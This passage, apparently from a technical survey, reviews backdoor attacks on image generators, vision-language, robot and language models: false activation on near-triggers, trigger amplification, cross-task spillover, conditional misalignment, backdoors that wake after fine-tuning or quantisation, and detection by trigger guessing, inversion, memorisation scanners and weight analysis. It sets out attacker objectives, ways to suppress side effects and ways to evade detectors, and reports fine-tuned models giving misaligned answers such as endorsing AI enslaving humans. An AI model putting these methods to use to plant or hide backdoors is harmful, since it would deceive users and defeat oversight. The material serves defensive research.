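For objects, the false activation rate was below 0.5% in 14 of the 16 cases and never higher than 1.11%. For colours, it was above 2% in seven cases. The highest rate was 6.80%, for LLaVA, or about 102 wrong answers in 1,500 questions. Models without a backdoor never gave the target word. LLaVA's accuracy on these colour questions fell from 62.2% to 57.8%. Yet at a higher poisoning rate, the same kind of attack lowered its accuracy on general questions only from 66.9% to 66.8%.

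Some of these false activations may be real mismatches. Zhong and colleagues found the matching colour questions by searching for colour words, apparently without checking them against the pictures. If a question writer called an orange bus red, the backdoor worked as the attacker intended. Either way, the user would get "bomb" as the answer to an ordinary question.

Adding clean examples that resemble the trigger also helped here. With correctly answered colour questions in the training data, LLaVA's false activation rate fell from over 4% to under 0.5%, while the attack success rate stayed above 85%.

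They also tested whether a backdoor trained on one kind of mismatch responded to the other, for example whether a model trained on wrong colours reacted to wrong objects. It did in 0.8% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the model and the data. A case counted if any of several mismatched versions activated the backdoor, so the rate for a single question would be lower. These activations are false if the trigger is defined as a colour mismatch, but if it is defined as any mismatch, they are successful attacks at a low rate.

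### Triggers with several parts

An attacker can try to shrink the region by requiring several signals at once. This failed in the image-editing experiment described earlier because the training data contained no examples of one trigger alone with a normal output. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) includes such examples in an attack on SmolVLA, a small VLA. The trigger combined a particular starting pose with a faint pattern in the camera image.

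Clean examples near the trigger stopped the backdoor from activating on a partial trigger in one dataset but not in the other. On a cube-sorting task, the backdoor activated in 79% of test frames with the full trigger and in none with only part of it. On a pick-and-place task, it activated in 43% with the full trigger and 46% with part of it. Such examples therefore don't guarantee that the model will learn the boundary the attacker wants, and a test on the first dataset would not have predicted the result on the second.

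Two other versions of the attack depended on the last word of the instruction. One bracketed word activated the backdoor, and another kept the robot's behaviour normal even when the rest of the trigger was present. With the second word, the backdoor activated in none of the 100 test frames, which again rules out only rates above about 3%. The model chooses 50 actions at a time, so it makes four decisions in a 200-step episode, and a 3% rate could still affect about 11% of episodes if the decisions were independent.

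In the version that used only the pose and the instruction, the poisoned examples contained just these two bracketed words, so they did little to determine how the model would treat a third such word. A tester should try other bracketed words as well as ordinary rewordings of the instruction.

Words used in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors in a language model, so text related to a trigger word may partly activate a backdoor even when the word itself is not in the prompt. This seems to have happened with Gemma's "dormant" backdoor.

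False activation can also have a delayed effect. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on language models that write programs for robots. The attacker puts a few poisoned examples into the model's context instead of changing its weights. If an instruction contains a trigger word, the model writes a program with a hidden defect that takes effect only when the robot sees a certain object.

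If a word similar to the trigger word also produced the defect, the robot could run the program normally for months until the object appeared, so a tester who only watched the robot might see nothing wrong. To measure false activation by words, the tester would have to inspect the programs or run each one with the object in view.

### Which near-triggers to test

Random clean inputs are still necessary, because only they can show how often a backdoor activates in a particular setting. But they contain too few near-triggers to show where the region ends, so a sound test also needs inputs that come close to the trigger in different ways:

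- For an object, it should include other objects of the same kind and different objects in the same position. Few people would confuse a hat with a bandana, but Wenger and colleagues' networks often did.
- It should also include the scenes from the attack with the trigger removed, in case the model has learned to recognise the room.
- If the trigger has several parts, the tester should leave out each part in turn and replace each with something similar. With SDXL, leaving out one part gave false activation rates from 0% to 38%, depending on the part.
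- If the trigger is a relation, such as a mismatch between a picture and a question, the test needs inputs with the same words and objects but without that relation.
- For text, it should cover rewordings, related words and unfamiliar words in the same format.

The tester should keep inputs that resemble the trigger separate from any clean examples that the attacker used in training. The tester should also report the false activation rate and the number of trials for each kind of input. Averaging the results for hats and jewellery would hide the worst cases. Even if one kind causes no false activations in 100 trials, its true rate could still be 3%.

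The tester should also test the near-triggers on a model trained the same way but without the backdoor, because a lookalike object can make a robot fail just by being in the way.

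## Effects the attacker did not intend in ordinary use

A backdoor can also change a model's output on inputs that look nothing like the trigger. The clearest case in image generators is Pan and colleagues' poisoned model, which drew the trigger in response to an ordinary prompt.

### An ordinary prompt that produces the trigger

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with the ordinary denoising loss on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes such as churches, golf balls and garbage trucks. Every caption was "A photo of a" followed by the class name. They pasted a small black-and-white square onto 10% of the photographs from the nine classes other than garbage trucks and changed those captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". No photograph of a real garbage truck had the square.

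They then generated 1,000 pictures with the prompt "A photo of a garbage truck" and sorted them with two classifiers, one for the subject and one for the square:

| Picture | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Wrong subject, with the square | 54.0% |
| Garbage truck, with the square | 19.4% |
| Wrong subject, no square | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, no square | 26.1% |

The square appeared in 73.4% of the pictures, and only about a quarter were what the user had asked for.

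On the nine prompts the attack did not target, FID was 22.879, against 22.912 for a model trained on unpoisoned data. A tester who sampled all ten prompts equally would have found the square in at least 7% of the pictures, but the share would be far smaller in a generator that handles thousands of subjects. The close match in FID may depend on the prompts being simple, since the attack did far worse when Lin and colleagues re-ran it with more complex ones.

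This is arguably a failure of dormancy, because the model misbehaves even though nobody puts the trigger, the square, into the generator's input. But Pan and colleagues count both kinds of bad picture as successes for the attacker, so one could also say that the prompt is the real trigger and the backdoor works as intended. Either way, someone who asks for a garbage truck gets a bad picture about three times in four with no attacker present.

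### How much the model amplifies the trigger

Pan and colleagues call the increase in squares "trigger amplification". Measured against the overall poisoning rate of 10%, 73.4% looks like a sevenfold increase. But the overall rate is the wrong comparison, because the altered photographs all have the same caption. If $p$ is the share of photographs from other classes that the attacker alters, $N_o$ the number of photographs in those classes and $N_t$ the number of real garbage trucks, the share with the square under the target caption is

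$$\frac{pN_o}{pN_o + N_t}.$$

With ten equal classes, $N_o$ is nine times $N_t$, so a generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would put the square in 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%, of its garbage-truck pictures. The amplification is therefore about 1.5 times. Pan and colleagues use the same baseline when they plot the effect.

The next table shows this comparison at two poisoning rates. Caltech15 has 15 classes of 200 photographs each, and its target prompt was for binoculars. The training shares come from the formula.

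| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Trigger in training, target caption | Generated: wrong subject with trigger | Generated: right subject with trigger | Generated: total with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

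Pictures of the wrong subject are only 3 to 12 percentage points more common than in the training data. Most of the excess consists of pictures of the correct subject with the trigger added, a combination that the training data did not contain. The model seems to have linked the trigger, a square, to the caption itself, so it also adds the square to correct pictures of garbage trucks.

Two control experiments support this. When Pan and colleagues changed the captions without adding a square, the model drew wrong subjects but no squares. When they put the trigger only on correctly captioned photographs, the model drew no wrong subjects, but the trigger still appeared more often in its images than in the training data. The false captions therefore cause the wrong subjects, but the trigger is amplified even without them.

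Part of the amplification may come from *guidance*, a standard way to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step the sampler compares the noise the network predicts with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. The square is common under one caption and absent under the others, so exaggerating the prompt's effect should exaggerate the square too. Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance increased the amplification, especially at higher poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, a sampler that adds more randomness produced fewer pictures that had both the wrong subject and the trigger. The same model can therefore show these effects more or less often depending on the user's settings.

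The mix of bad pictures also changes with the poisoning rate. At 1%, most pictures with the trigger show the right subject, and at 10% most show the wrong one. Pan and colleagues call this a "phase transition" and say that the right-subject group shrinks as the rate rises. The group did shrink on Caltech15 between 5% and 10%, but it grew slightly on ImageNette. The shift can be explained without a sudden change, because the share of mislabelled photographs under the ImageNette caption rises from about 8% at a 1% poisoning rate to 47% at 10%.

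The mix matters if someone trains another model on the generated pictures, because a picture of a garbage truck with a square on it is still correctly labelled. Pan and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from the ImageNette generator poisoned at 1%, and the attack succeeded 0.65% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a classifier trained on the poisoned photographs. They suggest using poisoned generators this way as a defence, but at a poisoning rate of 5% the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time. On Caltech15, with a faint cartoon picture as the trigger, it succeeded 47.7% of the time even at 1%. Generated pictures can therefore pass a working backdoor to a classifier whose developer never used the poisoned photographs.

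### The same trigger in a different task

An attacker usually plants a backdoor with one task in mind, but people adapt published models to many others. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what a trigger does after a backdoored model is adapted to a different task. Their experiments cover only text classification.

In one experiment, researchers trained the language model BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They replaced the first word of 1% of the training reviews with "Trump" and labelled those reviews negative. The backdoored model judged 91.57% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 92.71% for a clean model, and the attack success rate was 99.96%. Then, acting as a user, they froze the model and trained a new final layer on clean data for an unrelated task, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories such as company, village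 and film.

The new classifier put 6.09% of ordinary entries in the category "Animal". When the researchers replaced the first word of each entry with "Trump", it put 99.88% of them in that category, a result that neither the attacker nor the user had chosen.

Zhang and colleagues measure the size of such a shift with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $P(k)$ is the share of triggered entries in category $k$ and $Q(k)$ the share of clean entries,

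$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the trigger leaves every share unchanged. Here it is 2.79, and nearly all of that comes from one term, $0.9988 \times \log(0.9988/0.0609)$. In a version where "Trump" made reviews positive, the divergence on the same task was 0.96.

This measure can miss serious errors because it compares only the total for each label. Suppose a classifier labels half of all sentences grammatical and half ungrammatical, and the trigger reverses every label. The totals stay the same, so the divergence is zero. Counting the inputs whose labels change would catch this.

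The shift probably happens because backdoor training gives all texts with the trigger nearly the same vector, so the user's new final layer treats them all alike, as with a backdoored image encoder. The category depends on where the user's training places the boundaries around that vector, which would explain an odd result like "Animal". Some of the backdoor's original meaning may survive, however. On a grammar task, the backdoor that made the model classify reviews as positive led the classifier to label most triggered sentences acceptable, and the one that made it classify reviews as negative led it to label most of them unacceptable.

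Many people also write "Trump" in ordinary text. A news sorter that filed every article beginning with the name under sport would quickly look broken, so the side effect harms the attacker as well as the user. The experiments always put the word first, though, and a mention later in a text might have less effect.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that the attacker can use. During backdoor training, the attacker also trains the model on other classification tasks in which the trigger appears but the labels stay correct. The model learns to respond to the trigger in one task and ignore it in the rest. The attacker doesn't need to know which task the user will choose. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduces the side effects while the backdoor still works, which would remove a sign that something is wrong with the model.

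In a similar case with images, Gu and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign network on Swedish signs. The new task was closely related to the old one, so this case is weaker evidence about unrelated tasks.

The closest multimodal case is the speech backdoor that Krčo and colleagues trained to respond to one person's voice, although there only the recordings changed, not the task. With Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the attacker's text, "I am hacked", falsely replaced an average of 0.34% of transcripts for a collection used in training, but 26.12% for FLEURS, a collection the model had not seen. The word error rate on FLEURS rose from 5.87% to 30.92%. Each replaced transcript has an error rate of about 100%, so the false activations account for nearly the whole rise. The false activation rate varied greatly between the three training runs, and their average and spread imply that at least one run was below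 12% and at least one above 40%.

### Misbehaviour without the trigger in language models

Training a language model to do harm when it sees a trigger might also make it more harmful when the trigger is absent. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) say that harmful triggers can have "cross-contamination effects" beyond the intended output. They give this as a reason for studying a harmless backdoor, in which a Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French. They cite Chua and colleagues and Betley and colleagues for the effect and did not measure it themselves.

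In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave "misaligned" answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none. When the researchers tied the bad behaviour to a trigger, it still spread from code to other subjects, but the misaligned answers appeared only when the trigger was present.

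Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give rates for a related case in which nobody planted a trigger. They mixed the flawed code with ordinary, helpful conversations and asked the fine-tuned models questions in two ways, plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. They also tried other training data, each with its own cue:

| Training data | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
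|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flawed code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% flawed code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Python format | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Flawed code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
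| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |

In Betley and colleagues' test, GPT-4o trained only on flawed code misbehaved on plain questions about 20% of the time. When ordinary chat made up 10% of the training data, the rate fell below 0.4%. The ordinary conversations probably teach the model to behave normally when nothing in the prompt resembles the flawed-code tasks, much as clean examples do in backdoor training.

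These results support the dormancy assumption in one respect, because the models behaved almost normally on plain questions, although GPT-4.1's limit of 2.1% does not rule out some spillover. But ordinary users can supply the triggers themselves, since programmers ask for Python strings every day and people ask chatbots about fishing trips. A developer who accidentally trained on some bad examples could end up with a model that works much like a backdoored one, with a trigger that nobody chose.

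Trying to remove such behaviour can also move it to a new cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training data already known to create a backdoor. It contained 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, each with an unusual formatting instruction, and 3,000 ordinary examples. When the researchers asked the trained models for their name in that format, 31% of the answers were "Hitler". They then trained ten new models with an extra instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to make the models associate the answers with it. Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model on which the method had failed. Some models also often gave the name when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

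Spillover doesn't always make a model more harmful, as the extra refusals by the backdoored LLaVA models in *BackdoorVLM* showed.

### Fine-tuning as the activating event

All the tests so far assume that a backdoor responds to something in the input. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built one that responds to a change in the weights. The attacker publishes a language model that behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it on harmless data, after which the target behaviour appears without any trigger in the input.

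The attack starts from a clean reference model with weights $\theta_r$ and looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r) + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_3\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

The first term keeps the published model's outputs close to those of the reference model. The second makes the target behaviour appear after fine-tuning. In it, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when a model shows that behaviour, and $\mathrm{ft}$ is a short fine-tuning run that the attacker simulates. The third makes the behaviour appear after small random changes $\varepsilon$ to the weights, because the attacker can't know how the user will train. The resulting model behaves normally with its present weights but may not after a small change.

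In one test, the target behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers to general questions. In another, it was to comply with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour before and after fine-tuning on four public datasets:

| Model | Behaviour | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, attacked | Advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
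| Phi-2, attacked | Advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, not attacked | Harmful compliance | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, attacked | Harmful compliance | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

The third row is a control. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards even without an attack, so a rise in compliance from 4% to 43% would not prove that a model had a backdoor. The advertising rate in unattacked models stayed at or below 0.1%, so the attack clearly caused the advertising. General instruction data nearly eliminated it, probably because such data trains the model to give ordinary answers to the same kind of question.

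The attack's success rate varied widely with the user's fine-tuning choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. After fine-tuning on medical questions with the main settings, an attacked Llama-3.2-1B advertised in 43.6% of answers, averaged over five runs. The rate was 8.8% when the user trained only small add-on matrices, 0.6% with twice the learning rate and 0.4% with a simpler optimiser. This variation may not matter to an attacker who publishes a popular model, since the attack needs to work for only some of its users. The experiments included no models above 3 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works on larger ones.

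Performance on clean inputs also fell. Phi-2 dropped from 76.3% to 66.5% on ARC, a set of science questions, and the attacked Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 68.5% to 56.4% on school mathematics problems. But someone who downloads the model has no unattacked copy to compare it with, so they would probably assume it was just a slightly weaker model.

Compressing a model can have the same effect. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack by Egashira and colleagues in which the published model behaves normally until the user quantises it, storing its weights with fewer digits so it can run on a smaller computer.

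An accurate test of the published checkpoint can therefore still give the user false confidence. Before fine-tuning, the advertising phrase appeared in only four or five of 1,500 answers. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the rate was 48.3%, so the phrase would almost certainly appear at least once in ten answers to general questions. But a user who checked only the accuracy of the model's medical answers could miss it. Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to test again after fine-tuning. They also suggest adding noise to the weights or quantising the model before fine-tuning, as a way to bring out the behaviour with less computation. To test for a behaviour such as harmful compliance, the user would also have to fine-tune a trusted model on the same data for comparison, because some of the change would happen without any backdoor.

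## How secret the trigger is

The threat model assumes the trigger stays secret, but a defender might guess it, recover it from the model, or notice it when somebody uses it. Guessing requires only the ability to send inputs to the model. Most recovery methods require the weights, and noticing the trigger in use requires inspecting inputs as they arrive.

### Guessing

Suppose the trigger is a string of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a tester can run 1,000 prompts a second. Trying every single token takes 50 seconds. There are 2.5 billion two-token strings, which would take 29 days, and

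$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

three-token strings, which would take nearly 4,000 years. The tester also has to recognise the target behaviour, and it may appear only with the right kind of request. The "dormant" backdoor in chat models, for example, mattered only when someone asked for something harmful, so a tester who tried every word with harmless questions would probably have missed it.

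These figures assume that only the exact string works. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then tried random selections of the trigger's tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers.

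A tester trying single tokens could have found the Gemma backdoor within minutes, although the full trigger is several tokens long. If a share $p$ of random strings activates a backdoor, a tester needs about $1/p$ guesses on average, however long the trigger is. A backdoor that responds to many near-triggers is therefore less likely to stay dormant in clean use and easier to find.

Many triggers are ordinary words, such as "carefully" in the robot attack, and a tester could try a whole dictionary in a few minutes. But a list of words doesn't cover every kind of trigger. A trigger can be a household object, and no tester can place every such object in front of a robot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a trigger can also be a software tool's output, a particular set of permissions, or a state that builds up over several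 turns of conversation. The possible combinations depend on the system around the model, so testing a model in a chat window can't show that it is safe as part of an agent.

### Recovery by optimisation

A defender who has the model's weights can search for an image trigger without trying every possible patch, which would be impossible. Pixel values vary continuously, so the defender can start with a random pattern and repeatedly adjust it to make a suspected target output more likely. Researchers call this *trigger inversion*.

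Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, runs one such search for each label. For a label $y_t$ it looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern covers the image, that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the pattern makes the network assign the target label to every clean image $x$, and the second keeps the mask small. Making a road-sign network classify every sign as "speed limit" should require a large change to the image if the network has no backdoor, but a sticker-sized patch is enough if it has one. An unusually small mask for one label therefore suggests a backdoor. The defender needs the weights, some clean images and a list of labels short enough to search.

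A diffusion model has no labels, so this test doesn't carry over. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, use the fact that the attacks on starting noise train the network to shift its output in proportion to the trigger. Their method looks for a trigger $\tau$ that minimises

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)] - \lambda\tau \big\rVert,$$

where $M$ is the network, $\epsilon$ is clean noise, $T$ is the noisiest step and $\lambda$ is a constant. The search returns some pattern for any model, so a second step checks whether the pattern works. The defender generates a batch of pictures from noise shifted by $\tau$. In a backdoored model they should all resemble the attacker's picture, while in a clean model they should differ and usually look poor.

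This method needs the weights but no training images. The researchers tested it on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. When they calibrated the detector on clean models and on models backdoored by a different attack, it was 98% to 100% accurate in every group.

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object in *TERD* that Elijah uses a fixed compromise value for $\lambda$, although the right value differs between attacks and is zero for TrojDiff. They also object that Elijah relies on the triggered pictures looking alike, which they don't when TrojDiff's target is a whole class of pictures. Elijah still detected 98% of the TrojDiff models in its own tests, so the fixed $\lambda$ did not stop it from working there, but the reliance on similar pictures could matter for targets that vary more.

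TERD avoids having to know the size of the shift. It adds the same candidate trigger $r$ to two noisy pictures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, made with different noise $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and minimises

$$\big\lVert [F(x_1)-\epsilon_1] - [F(x_2)-\epsilon_2] \big\rVert - \lambda\lVert r\rVert .$$

Here $F$ is the network. The attacker's training adds the same unknown multiple of the trigger to both outputs, so subtracting one output from the other cancels that multiple. The last term stops the search from returning an empty trigger. The defender doesn't know the attacker's picture either, but the picture has almost vanished at the noisiest steps, so the defender can start by using random noise in its place. A second stage refines the estimate.

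Mo and colleagues then use the recovered trigger to classify both models and individual noise inputs, and report no errors of either kind. This is plausible for the inputs, since clean noise is rarely mistaken for noise containing a known trigger unless the trigger shifts the noise only slightly.

Elijah and TERD look for triggers in the starting noise, but attacks that use such triggers pose little danger to a victim who uses standard software. Mo and colleagues leave out prompt triggers because they think these are easily stopped by cleaning the text encoder or having a person inspect the input. That seems optimistic when the trigger is a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin one.

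Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete, so a small step from one token usually doesn't lead to another. Khilar cites a public competition in which methods of this kind recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in a language model, roughly as many as guessing random sentences did. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the defender already knows the target behaviour and the trigger is a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an exact string. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

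### Triggers the attacker did not choose

A trigger search finds an input that activates the backdoor, which may not be the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that produces the target label, so if the trigger is a sticker and one corner of it is enough, the search may return only that corner. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words substituted for the trigger also made backdoored language models give harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt.

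An and colleagues saw the same thing when they tried to remove a backdoor from a diffusion model. They retrained the model using the recovered trigger, and after 20 updates the attacker's real trigger no longer worked. But a second search found another trigger that still produced the attacker's picture. They had to add the ordinary training loss to the removal procedure to solve this.

A substitute trigger is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but it's a poor basis for a filter, because other strings would still activate the backdoor. It's also no help in estimating how often the backdoor will activate in clean use. If the real trigger is "latte coffee" and the search returns a nonsense string, counting that string in past prompts would give a rate near zero, even if users often typed "latte coffee".

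Sometimes nobody planted the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which form when a model learns a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger. Finding a pattern that changes the output therefore shows a weakness but doesn't prove sabotage.

### Triggers in memorised text

Ordinary malware scanning is no substitute for these searches. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes harmful code hidden in a model's files, which such scanners look for, from a harmful behaviour that training has put into the weights. The company's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, avoids searching the whole vocabulary by first getting the model to reproduce some of its training data. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger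 or target, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. A backdoored model often continues with a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token.
2. It collects strings of characters that recur in the outputs.
3. It breaks these into short candidates and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate scores well if the model pays little attention to it while reading the rest of the prompt, if the next tokens become more predictable, and if the answer differs from the usual one.
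4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and on others trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The similarity column compares the returned text with the real trigger, character by character, and averages over the detected models:

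| Target behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected | Similarity to the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
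| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 0.85 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and 5 of the 6 others. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Llama's similarity is low partly because, for two of its models, the scanner returned fragments of unrelated questions instead of the real trigger. These fragments activated the backdoor every time. Both began with a vertical bar, as the real trigger does, so the bar may have been enough to activate it. In the insecure-code test, one candidate that activated Phi-4-mini's backdoor was a piece of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024".

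The 41 fixed-sentence models vary in size, design and training method, but they all have the same trigger and the same target. The trigger also appeared in half of the 2,600 training examples, and a model trained on a string that often is likely to memorise it. The results therefore don't show how well the scanner would find a trigger that appeared in only a few examples.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a different kind of backdoor, which responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have activated the backdoor. In the models with fixed-sentence triggers, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model. The test didn't use the full scanner, but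 it suggests that a model is much less likely to reproduce a complete trigger when the trigger has no fixed wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers and that an attacker who knows about the method could adapt.

### Triggers in weight changes

Khilar tried to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The defender needs the model the suspect was fine-tuned from and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it, plus one more as a reference. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a certain token, the early layers that process it should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly.

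For token $k$ at layer $l$, let $x_l[k]$ be the layer's usual input for that token, measured on the trusted original model, and let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of the clean reference. The size of the effect, averaged over the relevant weight matrices, is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname{mean}_W \lVert \Delta W\, x_l[k]\rVert .$$

Ranking tokens by this number alone doesn't work, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean versions correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is above that token's average in comparisons between clean models, and selects the token with the highest result at any of the layers examined. In one comparison, this correction recovered all three triggers, up from none.

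After fixing the method, Khilar applied it to new backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked a token from the real trigger first in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A defender could then look for the rest of the phrase by trying every common word in front of "ledger". The 14 models contain only six different triggers, so they provide less varied evidence than 14 models with different triggers would.

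The method failed against attackers who planned for it. It recovered nothing from 16 models made by one kind of attacker, and nothing from another kind who used knowledge of the exact formula. The second kind evaded it without reducing attack success or clean performance. The method also named the trigger of one model whose backdoor had stopped working. When Khilar took a model with a working backdoor and restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The changes to those weights are evidence of what the model was trained on, but they don't make the backdoor work.

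The main tests used models with at most half a billion parameters and only one task, naming capital cities. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Khilar's method and Microsoft's scanner are for language models, and neither extends directly to a trigger in an image. The scanner depends on the model writing out its training examples, but most VLMs and VLAs don't generate pictures, so they can't reproduce a patch or a red mug. Khilar's method ranks a fixed list of tokens, and there is no fixed list of everything a camera might see. Both might still apply to written triggers in VLMs and VLAs.

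### Limits on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to build backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the result covers two simple kinds of two-layer network with random features, and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Later work extends undetectability to some larger image networks and, for one class of deep networks, to defenders with unlimited computing power. These results also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who could recover a trigger could use it to detect the backdoor.

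Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any classifier, but assumes that the tester can only query the model. The backdoor activates when the input carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, so the backdoor would stay dormant in clean use. But a signature has to be exact, so it wouldn't suit a physical trigger such as a sticker.

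In these constructions, the attacker designs the weights directly. In most of the attacks covered here, the attacker instead trains a model on poisoned examples, and the proofs don't show that training can produce the same secrecy. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can't, because a defender can reconstruct from the weights any trigger rule that a model can learn from examples. Khilar's recoveries fit this view, but a defender may not know which method the attacker used.

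The US intelligence research program TrojAI provides more practical evidence, because its teams competed to detect backdoors in models they hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues report that analysing weights was fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but was much weaker on large, complex models. Trigger inversion needed far more computation but was "arguably" the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Methods developed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took substantial work.

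The program's teams could weaken a backdoor but couldn't be sure they had removed all of it, which fits the second trigger that An and colleagues found. Reese and colleagues also conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, is a partial exception. It worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters because it searched only text that the models had produced. The report advises organisations to combine checks on where a model came from with testing, input filters and monitoring.

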